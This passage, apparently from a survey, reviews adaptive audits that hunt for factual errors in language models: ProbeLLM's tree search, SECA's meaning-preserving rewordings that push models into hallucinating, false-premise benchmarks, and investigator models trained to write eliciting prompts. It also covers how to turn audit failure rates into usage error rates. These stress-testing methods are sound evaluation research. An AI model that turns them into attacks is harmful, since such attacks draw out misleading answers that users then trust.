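An auditor that has found a weakness can keep asking about it or look for a different one. Decision theorists call the first option exploitation and the second exploration. An auditor that only exploits finds many errors quickly but may never leave the first weak area it finds. If it only explores, it covers more areas but rarely asks enough questions in any of them to tell a pattern from an isolated mistake. SEA mostly exploits, and it relies on pruning to drop lines of questioning that have stopped turning up errors.

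*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice explicit by adapting Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play board games. A game program tries out sequences of moves and spends more time on the promising ones. In ProbeLLM, each branch is a line of questioning, and a branch is promising if the target keeps failing on it.

1. The auditor asks questions from an existing benchmark until the target has failed a set number of them. These failures are the seeds, and each becomes a starting point in two trees, called Macro and Micro.
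2. A selection formula chooses one of the trees, then follows its branches down to a question that has room for another follow-up.
3. A language model, GPT-5.2 in the main experiments, writes the follow-up. In the Macro tree, it has to find a new topic. The auditor groups the existing questions by their embeddings and shows GPT-5.2 a typical question from each group, so that it knows what to avoid. In the Micro tree, GPT-5.2 stays on the topic and changes a detail, such as the person or place in the question.
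4. GPT-5.2 can search the web and run Python code, both to write the question and to establish the answer key.
5. The target answers, and a judge compares its answer with the key.
6. The auditor updates the record of every question on the path that led to the new one. It then returns to step 2, up to 100 times for each seed benchmark.

Suppose the search has reached question u and is choosing among the follow-ups below it. Each follow-up v gets the score

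score(v) = E(v)/N(v) + β √(ln N(u) / N(v))

Here N(v) is the number of new questions the auditor has generated by going through v, and E(v) is how many of those the target failed. The first term is the failure rate so far, which favours exploitation. The second is an exploration bonus, scaled by the constant β, which is larger for follow-ups with few visits. The search picks the follow-up with the highest score.

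For example, suppose u has had 12 visits. Ten went through child A and produced six failures, and two went through child B and produced one, so the failure rates are 0.6 and 0.5. Since ln 12 ≈ 2.485, the square root is about 0.50 for A and 1.11 for B.

| | Child A: 6 failures in 10 visits | Child B: 1 failure in 2 visits | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85 | 0.50 + 0.56 = 1.06 | B |
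| β = 0.1 | 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65 | 0.50 + 0.11 = 0.61 | A |

The search picks B with the larger β, because two visits are too few to rule B out, but stays with A, which has the better record, when β is smaller. The choice changes at a β of about 0.16.

The bonus shrinks as B gets more visits. If β is 0.5 and the target answers the next question under B correctly, B's record becomes one failure in three, and its score falls to 0.80. A's score rises slightly to 0.85 because the parent has now had 13 visits. The search then goes back to A, which has the higher score. If the target gets the question wrong instead, B's score rises to 1.13 and the search stays there.

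The selection formula doesn't quite match the goal Huang and colleagues set for the search. They want many distinct failure modes, with enough examples of each, and suggest measuring success by counting the failures in each mode only up to a cap. With a cap of five, 20 failures of one kind score five points, while five failures of each of four kinds score 20. But the formula counts the twentieth failure of one kind as much as the first of another. The push towards variety comes mostly from the Macro tree's instruction to find new topics. The paper's proof that the search converges on the best option has the same limitation, because it defines "best" as the area with the highest failure rate.

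### Turning failures into failure modes

A list of several hundred wrong answers is of little use as a diagnosis, so ProbeLLM's last stage tries to sort them into failure modes and describe each one.

ProbeLLM has GPT-5.2 describe how each wrong answer differs from the answer key, then embeds the question and this description together. Embedding the questions alone would mostly group them by subject, putting two chemistry questions together even if the target misremembered a number in one and misread the other. A clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, then looks for dense groups and leaves out isolated failures as "noise".

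A language model then writes a description of each group. It is given a few typical failures from the middle of the group and some from the edge, each edge case paired with the most similar question that the target got right. The successes are included to keep the description from being too broad. If a target gets the boiling point of triphosgene wrong but that of phosgene right, "fails on boiling points" is too broad, and the auditor has to look for what separates the two.

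One published failure mode concerns database design. When asked to design a library database without redundant information, the target created a separate table of authors but also left an author column in the table of books. GPT-5.2's description of the failure mode attributes it to copying familiar templates without checking them against the rules. This is a plausible guess at the cause, but the clustering shows only that similar failures occurred together. The other published example involves slips in binary arithmetic, so neither is a gap in factual knowledge. An audit of GPT-5.2 itself found a more factual cluster of failures on hyperfine splitting, a fine detail in the spectra that chemists use to study unpaired electrons.

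Five annotators, all computer science students, checked the results. In one test, they saw four failures from one cluster and one from outside it, and they identified the outside failure 93.3% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. They also agreed with the judge on every answer they reviewed, though they found about 6% of the answer keys wrong or doubtful.

The clusters are less surprising given how the search works. Micro writes close variants of questions that the target has failed, and if several of these fail too, they form a dense group almost automatically. This affects the comparison with AutoDetect. On Llama 3.1 8B, 60.9% of the failures AutoDetect found fell outside any cluster, compared with 37.0% for ProbeLLM. Huang and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign of cleaner discoveries, but it may also reflect the number of near-duplicates, and an isolated failure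 can be genuine. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the target, half of the failures ProbeLLM found belonged to no cluster.

A theorem in the paper sets a similarly low bar for confirming a failure mode. If the target has a probability of at least p of failing each variant of a failed question, then n independent variants will produce another failure with probability at least 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1 and n = 20, this lower bound is 88%. But a target that fails one variant and answers the other 19 correctly hardly has a systematic weakness.

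As a more practical check, Huang and colleagues trained two models on a mixture of failures and correctly answered questions. Both improved on difficult questions from ProbeLLM's searches, with gains continuing up to about 150 to 200 training examples, and their scores on ordinary benchmark questions stayed stable. Some of the improvement may come from similarities between the training and test questions. In *Structural Entropy Guided Agent for Detecting and Repairing Knowledge Deficiencies in LLMs*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) also look for knowledge gaps so that they can generate training data to fill them.

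### What ProbeLLM found

Huang and colleagues audited 12 models, starting from five benchmarks. MMLU covers academic subjects, and TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions. The other three are less about facts: SuperGLUE tests language understanding, MBPP tests simple programming, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation. The table gives the percentage of the search's questions that each model failed, with the average across the five benchmarks in the last column.

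| Target | MMLU | SuperGLUE | MBPP | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 36 | 31 | 32 | 46 | 40 | 37.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47 | 39 | 39 | 35 | 39 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36 | 43 | 46 | 41 | 43 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38 | 46 | 54 | 43 | 38 | 43.8 |
| Devstral | 66 | 44 | 50 | 45 | 47 | 50.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68 | 50 | 62 | 59 | 54 | 58.6 |
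| Ministral 14B | 70 | 65 | 64 | 62 | 64 | 65.0 |
| Phi-4 | 70 | 59 | 78 | 52 | 69 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65 | 65 | 76 | 71 | 56 | 66.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 69 | 76 | 64 | 64 | 69.2 |
| Granite 4.0 | 72 | 75 | 83 | 68 | 70 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 71 | 90 | 75 | 78 | 80.0 |

All 12 models date from 2024 or 2025. The broad order is believable, with small or older models mostly at the bottom, but a gap of a few points between two models means little. Huang and colleagues report a second set of results for GPT-4o mini, with an error rate of 71% instead of 65% from the MMLU seeds and 65% instead of 76% from the MBPP seeds. The mix of questions also differed. From the MMLU seeds, Macro accounted for 54% of the questions in one set of results and 16% in the other.

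In a separate comparison of OpenAI's models over time, the average error rate fell from 75% for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to 29% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and the number of clusters fell from 16 to 5. Because the search follows failures, the 29% is not an error rate for ordinary use.

The failure rate depends a good deal on which model writes the questions. Huang and colleagues repeated the audit on four targets with two other models in GPT-5.2's place. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 31% of the questions when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 56% when Llama 3.3 70B did. The other three targets also failed more of Llama's questions. This is odd, because Llama is much the weaker of the two writers. Perhaps more of its answer keys were wrong.

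### Which parts of ProbeLLM do the work

None of the experiments tests how well ProbeLLM does without Macro, without Micro or without the tree search. Huang and colleagues plot the error rate against the share of questions that came from each tree, find no consistent relationship, and conclude that the search has to balance the two trees adaptively. But those shares depended on what the search was finding, so the plot can't show what would have happened under Macro alone or Micro alone. Testing a version that picks its next branch at random would be just as informative as removing one of these parts, since it would show whether the selection formula improves the search.

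The ablations they did run concern other settings. Error rates rose with search depth on four of the five benchmarks, but on the fifth, SuperGLUE, they dipped at the fourth level. This fits the idea that following up failures leads to more failures. Questions that GPT-5.2 wrote using web search or Python exposed more errors than simple rewordings did. The clusters were fairly stable when the clustering settings changed. Pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting did so under 55% to 82% of the settings on average, depending on the target.

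ProbeLLM found much higher error rates than two earlier methods, AutoDetect and PAIR, when all three used the same question writer and tested Llama 3.1 8B. On questions generated from MMLU seeds, the model failed 86% of ProbeLLM's, 67% of AutoDetect's and 46% of PAIR's. But ProbeLLM's search begins with questions that the model has already failed, while the other two begin with ordinary benchmark questions. The judges in the other two methods also use graded scales with a cut-off, instead of marking answers right or wrong. Huang and colleagues present the comparison only as a reference point, since PAIR was built to get models to break their safety rules.

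ProbeLLM is cheap enough for others to run the missing experiments. A new question costs less than ten cents on average, including the judging and the tools, so a full 500-question audit of one target should cost less than $50.

### What each search can reach

SEA can only find errors about subjects its corpus covers. Wikipedia is large, but it contains little about a company's internal procedures or last week's court rulings, so SEA would miss a target's mistakes about these. An organisation could replace Wikipedia with its own documents, provided they are accurate. Within the corpus, SEA can reach details that no question writer would think of, because it starts from the text rather than relying on a model to choose what to ask about.

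Its reliance on similarity is a subtler limit. Suppose a target tends to confuse the year in which a law was passed with the year in which it took effect. This is a single failure mode, but the examples are scattered across tax, fisheries and divorce. A search that moves from one paragraph to others on similar subjects would find a few of the errors in each area it reached and record them as separate gaps in knowledge. ProbeLLM is more likely to connect such errors because it clusters them partly by how the target went wrong. But the clustering happens after the search has ended, so it helps only if Macro has already reached several of these areas.

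ProbeLLM doesn't need a corpus, and Macro can move beyond the subjects of the seed questions, but the search still depends on where it starts. Seeds from a programming benchmark lead to different failures from seeds about history. Beyond the seeds, the search depends on which questions GPT-5.2 can generate. Users can supply their own starting questions, which is probably the better choice for anyone interested in one particular use.

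Every ProbeLLM question also needs an answer that the auditor can verify. "When did the treaty come into force?" qualifies, but "Why did the treaty fail?" has many acceptable answers, and Huang and colleagues leave open-ended questions to future work. Their library database example shows that a search can easily produce such questions anyway. The published key is only one of many good designs for that database, so a judge that compared designs too literally would mark a sound alternative as a failure.

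## Varying the wording and the premises of a question

A target model that gets a question about an obscure railway wrong has probably never learned the answer. SEA and ProbeLLM search for subjects where this happens. Other auditors start from a fact the target can already state and change how they ask about it. If the target then answers incorrectly, the likely problem is unstable recall, and teaching it the fact again may not help.

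The auditor can reword the question while keeping its meaning, or build a false statement into it and see whether the target objects.

### Searching for a rewording

*SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) searches for rewordings that make a particular wrong answer more likely. In one example, the target model is asked "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" and correctly picks 12 from four options. When the question is reworded as "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?", the model picks 8 and supports this with a made-up series of divisions.

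SECA requires the two questions to be equivalent, which is stricter than being similar. "24 = 2p" and "24 = 3p" are very similar, but p has a different value in each. Two questions are equivalent if each implies the other, the new one adds and omits nothing important, and both have the same meaning and the same correct answer. Let x₀ be the original question, x a rewording, and y* the wrong option that the target considers most likely. SECA tries to

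maximise log P(y* | x), subject to E(x, x₀) = 1

P(y* | x) is the probability that the target answers x with y*, and E is 1 if the questions are equivalent and 0 otherwise. The proposer, GPT-4.1 nano, writes rewordings, and the checker, GPT-4.1 mini, decides whether they are equivalent to the original.

1. The search starts with three copies of the original question.
2. The proposer writes three rewordings of each, nine in all.
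3. The auditor measures how likely each rewording makes y*, and drops any that do no better than the best one so far.
4. The checker compares the remaining rewordings with the original question and rejects any that aren't equivalent.
5. The auditor keeps the three most effective questions, old or new, and returns to step 2, for up to 30 rounds.

The checker costs more to run than the proposer, but applying it only to rewordings that would improve the search limits the cost. It compares each one with the original question because small changes could otherwise add up over 30 rounds. Some changes in meaning still get through. One series of candidates begins with "What is the wild progenitor of maize?" and ends with "Which historical plant is acknowledged as the ancestor of modern maize?", which no longer asks for a wild plant.

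### How often the rewordings worked

Liang and colleagues tested seven target models, released between 2023 and 2025, on 347 multiple-choice MMLU questions in 16 subjects. They chose questions for which every target gave the correct option the highest probability. A rewording succeeded if the target picked a wrong option and GPT-4.1 then judged that the target's explanation contained a hallucination.

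Their main measure counts a question as a success if this happens at least once in 30 tries. The table also gives the single-try rate. Each figure is the unweighted average of the published rates for the 16 subjects.

| Target | Original, 1 try | Reworded, 1 try | Original, 30 tries | Reworded, 30 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 29% | 56% | 83% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4% | 23% | 47% | 81% |
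| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 6% | 11% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1% | 25% | 5% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 17% | 7% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 18% | 1% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 13% | 2% | 28% |

The targets' answers vary somewhat at random, so a target can get even the original question wrong if the auditor asks it often enough. Llama 3.1 8B got more than half of the unchanged questions wrong at least once in 30 tries, so much of its 83% figure comes from repeated asking. GPT-4o mini gives clearer evidence that rewording causes errors, because it almost never failed on the original wording but failed 18% of the reworded questions at the first attempt. Users normally ask a question once, so the single-try columns are probably more useful.

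Not all of these failures come from poor recall. GPT-4o mini failed 46% of the mathematics questions within 30 tries, compared with 11% in philosophy and 7% in international law. Liang and colleagues suggest that subjects that mainly test knowledge are less vulnerable than those that require reasoning. However, GPT-4o mini also failed 46% of the clinical knowledge questions, which doesn't fit this pattern.

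Some of the targets' initial correct answers may also have been lucky guesses, since random guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. Requiring all seven targets to be right removes many of these guesses, but it would be better to ask each question in several ordinary wordings first and keep only the questions the target gets right every time.

### Whether the meaning survived

Liang and colleagues found almost no equivalence errors in SECA's rewordings, but they measured these errors with the same checker that had already approved the rewordings. One human annotator considered 77% of the accepted rewordings equivalent to the original, and a second considered 68% equivalent.

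The share may be even lower among the successful rewordings, because a rewording that slightly changes the question is more likely to draw a different answer, and the search keeps it if the checker misses the change. If the annotators' figures do hold for the successful rewordings, removing those they would reject would lower GPT-4o mini's 28% to about 20%, still far above the 1% for the original wording. So the effect is probably real, but smaller than the headline figures.

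### What the auditor needs to see

SECA needs the probability a model assigns to each answer letter, but not access to the model's internal workings. The prompt ends with "The correct answer is option:", so the letter should come next. SECA therefore can't test models whose providers don't reveal these probabilities. Reasoning models are also hard to test, because they write a long and unpredictable amount of text before they answer.

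*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) avoids the first problem by replacing the probability with a judge's score. The judge checks each answer for five signs of hallucination, and the search keeps the equivalent rewording that scores highest. With this version of SECA, about a quarter of GPT-5 mini's originally faithful answers became unfaithful on two question sets, and 70% did on a third.

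But these figures measure faithfulness to a supplied document rather than factual accuracy. The documents in the third set contradict common knowledge by design, so a target can fail by stating the truth. Sharma and colleagues also count an unwarranted "I can't answer that" as a failure. An auditor could use the same search to test factual accuracy, but the judge would need a reliable answer key.

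### Slipping in a false detail

Rewording a question without changing its meaning leaves the target model's task the same, but adding a false detail also requires the model to detect the error. If it doesn't, the auditor can ask for that detail directly to find out whether the model lacks the correct information or only failed to detect the error.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Generative Search Engine on Adversarial Factual Questions*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) altered details in true statements from Wikipedia and tested AI search engines on them. When they altered the numbers, Bing's chatbot in its "balanced" mode gave wrong answers 55.3% of the time, and PerplexityAI did so 54.2% of the time. When they replaced each number with a blank to fill in, both rates fell to zero. Both systems could find the right number but often failed to use it when the question contained a wrong one.

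### False premises in health, finance and law

In *AdversaRiskQA*, Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 400 questions that begin with a confident false claim, usually introduced by "As we know". Half the questions are about health, a quarter about finance and a quarter about law, with equal numbers of basic and advanced questions in each subject. GPT-5 drafted the questions from existing fact-checks, textbooks and legal answers, and people then reviewed the drafts.

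One basic health question, about who performed the first successful heart transplant, includes the false premise that this was the first successful human organ transplant. The first was a kidney transplant, in 1954. The judge, GPT-5 mini, passes a reply only if a reader would realise from it that the premise was wrong. Of the six targets, only GPT-5 passed.

Qwen3-Next-80B has the highest average score in the paper, 94.7%, but Szelestey and colleagues first removed the 175 questions, out of 400, to which at least one target had given an invalid reply. Some of these replies were empty, while others repeated the question or contained stray instructions.

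| Target | Invalid replies | Accuracy, all 400 questions | Accuracy, remaining 225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 90.2% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 40 | 78.2% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 94 | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 | 71.5% | 76.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7 | 71.0% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77 | 69.3% | 85.5% |

This is much like the difference between accuracy and attempted accuracy. Qwen3-Next-80B corrected the premise in 291 of its 306 valid replies (95%), but it gave no valid reply to almost a quarter of the questions. GPT-5 gave a valid reply to every question. However, GPT-5 had also drafted the questions, so its lead should be treated with some of the caution that applied to GPT-4o in FACT-AUDIT.

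Advanced questions were harder than basic ones in health and finance but easier in law, where average accuracy was 76.0% on advanced questions and 70.0% on basic ones. Szelestey and colleagues think this may be because the training data includes common legal myths.

All the premises in AdversaRiskQA are meant to sound certain. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) varied the strength of the false assumption and found that this affected models' responses. Reasoning models were 2% to 11% more accurate than other models, but still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false assumptions.

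### The premises that fooled every model

A reply to the transplant question fails if it names Christiaan Barnard, who performed the first human heart transplant in 1967, without correcting the premise, even though it answers the user's question and contains nothing false. The target models were instructed to give only the essential information, which made them more likely to leave out the correction.

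Several of the questions that all six targets failed have more serious problems. One describes the cash-to-revenue ratio as a common measure of solvency, then asks what a high debt-to-equity ratio indicates. A target can answer the second part without considering the first. Another treats the claim that glucosamine has no effect on lifespan as false, although that is far from settled.

In the questions that every target passed, the premise tends to be more closely linked to what is asked. For example, one question is why advisers recommend keeping an emergency fund in cash, with the premise that cash is the least liquid asset. The natural answer is that cash is available immediately, which contradicts the premise even without an explicit correction.

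### Did the falsehood spoil the rest of the answer?

Szelestey and colleagues also checked whether a false premise leads to other errors in the answer. They asked one target, Qwen3-30B, each question with and without the premise. A language model split the answers into separate facts, and another checked them with web search. The average answer contained 7.70 correct facts with the false premise and 7.65 without it. There was no significant correlation between planted falsehoods and the factuality of the answers.

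The average combines opposite effects in different subjects. In health, answers to questions with a false premise had 0.80 fewer correct facts, while in law they had 0.97 more. The law answers may have had more correct facts because the false premise led to longer replies. For basic law questions, the number of facts per answer rose from 6.4 to 8.1.

Some of the comparisons were also faulty. One finance question contains a false claim about fiat money and then asks in what scenarios "this" plays a decisive role. When the premise is removed, "this" refers to nothing, and Qwen3-30B wrote about data analysis instead.

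Even a perfect comparison would miss the most obvious harm, a false premise left uncorrected, because it counts only errors in the answer. One prompt claims that the human body has 106 bones (an adult has 206) and asks which is the longest. Qwen3-30B correctly named the femur, and all seven facts in its answer passed the check, but the published part of the reply doesn't correct the number of bones. The result suggests that false premises didn't cause many new errors in this one model, although it is weak evidence that they are harmless.

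### Training a model to write the questions

SECA starts a new search for every question. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) do most of the searching in advance by training a model, which they call an investigator, to write prompts that bring out a described behaviour.

The investigator first learns to predict ordinary prompts from the target's responses to them. It then writes several prompts for each desired response, and further training reinforces the prompts that make that response more likely. Later rounds penalise strategies from earlier rounds, because the investigator would otherwise keep using a single strategy, such as telling the target to repeat a sentence.

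Li and colleagues looked for hallucinations by starting with wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. One investigator model writes a response that would support the wrong answer, and a second writes a prompt likely to produce that response. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, they got the intended hallucination within 25 tries in 85.2% of cases. Combining three rounds of training, for 75 tries in all, raised this to 93%. An investigator trained only to predict prompts from responses reached 81.7%, so the later training added fairly little.

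One success concerns the myth that red makes bulls angry. The investigator asked what visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull, and the target replied that the movement and colour of the cape stimulate the animal's instinct to chase. This is a good find because the question sounds natural and doesn't mention the myth.

Another success is much less convincing. The misconception was that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The investigator wrote a dramatic first-person account of being bitten, and the target continued the story, describing an enzyme in the vampire's saliva. Most readers would call this fiction, but the judge only had to decide whether the response supported the wrong answer.

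An investigator trained against a judge will learn whatever the judge rewards, including its mistakes. Li and colleagues saw some cases of this in their experiments and suggest giving the judge tools or a database. The hallucination test is especially vulnerable to this problem because Llama 3.1 8B was both the target and the judge during training, a double role like GPT-4o's in FACT-AUDIT. SECA's equivalence check limits how much a question can change, whereas an investigator can replace a factual question with a story.

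### When a failure is a fair mark against the model

A fair test uses wording that a person might plausibly write, regardless of how often people do. Most of SECA's published rewordings are stiff but understandable. It is harder to imagine a real user making a false claim and then asking an unrelated question. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) uses a more natural format, placing the false claim inside a routine request, such as one to explain why GPT-4's parameter count reached 10 trillion. It finds that such requests make models less likely to correct the false claim.

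The premise also has to be false. For *Knowing but Not Correcting*, reviewers checked by hand that each premise contained an objectively false and verifiable claim. The GPT-4 example shows how hard it is to meet this standard. OpenAI didn't disclose the parameter count when it released GPT-4, so the figure of 10 trillion is unsupported, but a target model can't easily prove it wrong.

An audit needs questions with true premises just as much, because a model that objected to every premise could get full marks on AdversaRiskQA, whose scored questions all have false ones. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) includes answerable questions as a control in its audit of a small on-device model. The model made up an answer to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises but wrongly refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable ones, so its problem was clearly too little caution. The opposite error also does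 harm. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak checking of a question's assumptions makes ordinary answers worse.

A single pass-or-fail mark is also too crude for many replies. When Hu and colleagues asked whether a 2019 esports final had taken place in Busan, Bing answered "Yes, indeed!" and then correctly placed the event in Paris. Of 200 wrong answers they sampled, 32% contradicted themselves this way. Two separate marks would be more informative, one for whether the target endorsed the premise and one for whether it gave the correct fact. Bing did both, while a reply that names Barnard and never mentions kidneys does neither.

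## What the failures found by an adaptive search do and do not show

Even when every question is fair, an adaptive audit's failure rate is not the model's error rate in ordinary use, and the failure rates of two models are not directly comparable. Some apparent failures may also be the auditor's mistakes.

### From the audit's failure rate to the error rate in use

Suppose people ask a model about only two topics. Topic A makes up 95% of their questions, and the model gets 2% of these wrong. Topic B makes up the other 5%, and the model gets 40% wrong. The error rate in use is

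0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.039, or 3.9%

An adaptive auditor soon discovers that the model is weak on B. If it asks about B 80% of the time, it sees a failure rate of

0.20 × 0.02 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.324, or 32.4%

The model is the same in both calculations, and only the mix of questions has changed.

To get back to the error rate in use, the auditor can apply the importance-sampling weights from FACT-AUDIT's equations. With p(x) as the usage distribution, q(x) as the proposal distribution and F(x) as the chance that the target fails question x, multiplying and dividing by q(x) gives

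Σ p(x) F(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × F(x)

The left side is the error rate in use. The right side is an average over the auditor's own questions, with each failure multiplied by a weight, w(x) = p(x)/q(x). Here the weights are 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 for A and 0.05/0.80 = 0.0625 for B. The table shows the expected results of an audit with 1,000 questions.

| Topic | Questions | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
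|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 4 | 4.75 | 19 |
| B | 800 | 320 | 0.0625 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 324 | | 39 |

The weighted total is 39 per 1,000, or 3.9%.

This estimate is correct on average, but almost half of it comes from the four failures on topic A. If the auditor had found six, the estimate would rise to 4.85%. Even with perfect weights, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points, compared with 0.61 for 1,000 questions drawn at random from real use, so the audit is less precise about the overall error rate than a random sample of the same size. The most precise estimate would come from asking about B roughly 19% of the time. A search for failures asks about B far more often than that because it doesn't take into account how common a question is.

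*Generative Active Testing* (2026) shows the same problem on a set of medical questions. The weighted estimate had an error of 0.00531, compared with 0.00166 for a plain average, which is biased in theory. The method picked a cluster of questions and then a question within it. Multiplying the two probabilities gave some questions a very small chance of selection and therefore a very large weight. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, suggests choosing more questions uniformly at random if repeated runs give different scores.

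Weighting also can't correct for questions that the auditor never asks. If the auditor asked nothing about topic A, the weighted estimate would be 2.0%, and no one could tell from the data that 1.9 points were missing. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) makes the same point about benchmarks that exclude some questions by a fixed rule. The point applies equally to the questions that Cheng and colleagues filtered out of FACTS Parametric.

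### Does FACT-AUDIT give an upper bound?

Lin and colleagues can't calculate the weights for FACT-AUDIT, so they argue that leaving them out at least gives an upper bound:

E_q[F w] ≤ E_q[F]

E_q is the average over the auditor's questions. The stated reason for omitting the weights p(x)/q(x) is that the auditor samples only where they are below 1, so including them could only lower the result.

However, the weights can't all be below 1 if the auditor is able to reach everything that users ask. Their average is

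E_q[w] = Σ q(x) × p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x) = 1

An auditor that asks some questions more often than users do must ask others less often. By the definition of covariance, Cov_q(F, w) = E_q[F w] − E_q[F] × E_q[w]. Since E_q[w] = 1, this becomes

E_q[F w] = E_q[F] + Cov_q(F, w)

The bound therefore holds only if the covariance is zero or negative. It is negative when the auditor over-samples the questions the target tends to fail. In the two-topic example, the covariance is 0.039 − 0.324 = −0.285, so the bound holds easily. But if the auditor asked about B only 1% of the time, it would see a failure rate of 2.4%, below the true 3.9%.

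It isn't clear whether FACT-AUDIT meets this condition. The Appraiser's new scenarios probably help, because they target known weaknesses. But the Prober's instructions lead it away from obscure facts, and the failure rate fell as the Prober wrote more tests. The audit could understate the error rate for users who often ask about obscure facts.

The inequality holds in the region where p(x)/q(x) is below 1, but restricting it to that region leaves out errors everywhere else. In the example, the region is topic B, which accounts for 2.0 of the 3.9 points.

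The bound also applies to F rather than to FACT-AUDIT's main metric, the insight mastery rate, which counts only grades of 3 or below. Lin and colleagues make F proportional to one divided by the grade, so even a perfect 10 adds a little to the total.

### When nobody knows p or q

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that both distributions are intractable. Knowing q(x) would require the probability that GPT-4o writes a particular test, given everything in the memory pool, and that probability changes after every answer. Knowing p(x) would require data on what people ask, which model providers have but outside auditors usually don't.

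Choosing from a fixed pool is easier than writing new questions. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) describes methods that give each unused question a known chance of selection. The plain average error on the selected questions is biased, but a weighted formula called LURE gives an unbiased estimate of the average error over the pool. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) also aims to estimate the pool's average from a small labelled subset. These estimates apply beyond the pool only to the extent that the pool is representative.

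An auditor that writes its own questions could sort them and a sample of real users' questions into the same topics, then weight the target's failure rate on each topic by that topic's share of users' questions. This removes much of the distortion, but some remains because the auditor also tends to ask harder questions than users do within a topic. If the target fails 60% of the auditor's questions about B but only 40% of users' questions about B, the weighted estimate is 4.9% instead of 3.9%.

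Running two separate tests is usually better. A random sample of users' questions measures the error rate, and an adaptive search looks for failure modes. The auditor can then check how often each failure mode comes up in use. For example, if one in 2,000 users' questions is of a certain kind and the target gets 75% of those wrong, they add 0.0375 percentage points to the error rate. That is small, but it could matter a great deal if the questions are about drug doses.

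Without usage data, the auditor can report that a weakness exists and how consistently it appears in closely related questions, but not how often users will encounter it.

### Comparing models that faced different questions

The simplest way to compare models fairly is to give them all the same random sample of questions. But it can take a lot of questions to tell apart two models that rarely make errors, and the sample may miss their rare weaknesses.

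Song and colleagues tested each of seven models on the questions that SEA had found while searching for errors in the others. The questions found for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were relatively easy for other models, while those found for DeepSeek-V3 were harder. This confirms that the sets differ in difficulty, so each model's error rate on its own set is a poor basis for a ranking. OpenAI's o1-mini did badly across the sets, which is better evidence of a general weakness than its score on its own set. A fair comparison of two models would use only questions found for models other than those two, since SEA's search favours questions that its target fails.

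Even then, a model closely related to the one that guided the search may be at a disadvantage. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that filtered benchmarks could be unfairly hard for models built on the same pretrained model as the filter.

Li explains how a similar penalty arises when a panel of models votes on which questions to keep. With a panel of four, for example, a benchmark might keep a question only if fewer than half of the models answer it correctly. If exactly one of the other three gets a question right, the benchmark keeps it only if model A gets it wrong. A's vote can therefore remove only questions that A answered correctly. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Li also found a modest disadvantage for models that hadn't voted but belonged to the same model line as half of the panel.

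Excluding questions can also reverse a ranking without any such bias. Let W be the share of questions that a benchmark leaves out. Li gives the difference between two models over all the questions as

overall difference = (1 − W) × difference on kept questions + W × difference on excluded questions

Suppose the benchmark keeps only the difficult 20% of the questions, and model X beats model Y by three points on these. Y would still be better overall if it led by more than 0.75 points on the other 80%. So a model can lead on difficult questions and still be worse overall if it is slightly worse at ordinary ones.

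A third option is a held-out set, for which the auditor writes new questions about the failure modes already found and gives every model the same fixed list. Reusing the original failures would be unfair to the model that produced them, because it got some of those questions wrong by chance. If a model gets certain questions wrong half the time, an audit that keeps only failures records a 100% failure rate on them, but asking them again would give a rate of about 50%. Taking failure modes from searches of several models also helps keep the list from concentrating on one model's weaknesses. The results show which model handles these known problems best.

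### Estimating the rate of a rare failure

A model's answers vary from one try to the next, so it may answer the same question correctly thousands of times and then get it wrong. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability. If a model answers a question 2,000 times without an error, we can conclude only, with 95% confidence, that its error rate on that question is below about 0.15%.

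Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to measure such rates more cheaply. They keep the question fixed and change the model:

1. They collect examples with and without the unwanted behaviour and compute the average difference in the model's internal activations.
2. They add this difference to the activations while the model writes, a technique called activation steering, which makes the behaviour more common.
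3. They bring the steered model closer to the original, for example by mixing the two models' word probabilities, and choose the settings that should give the most stable estimate.
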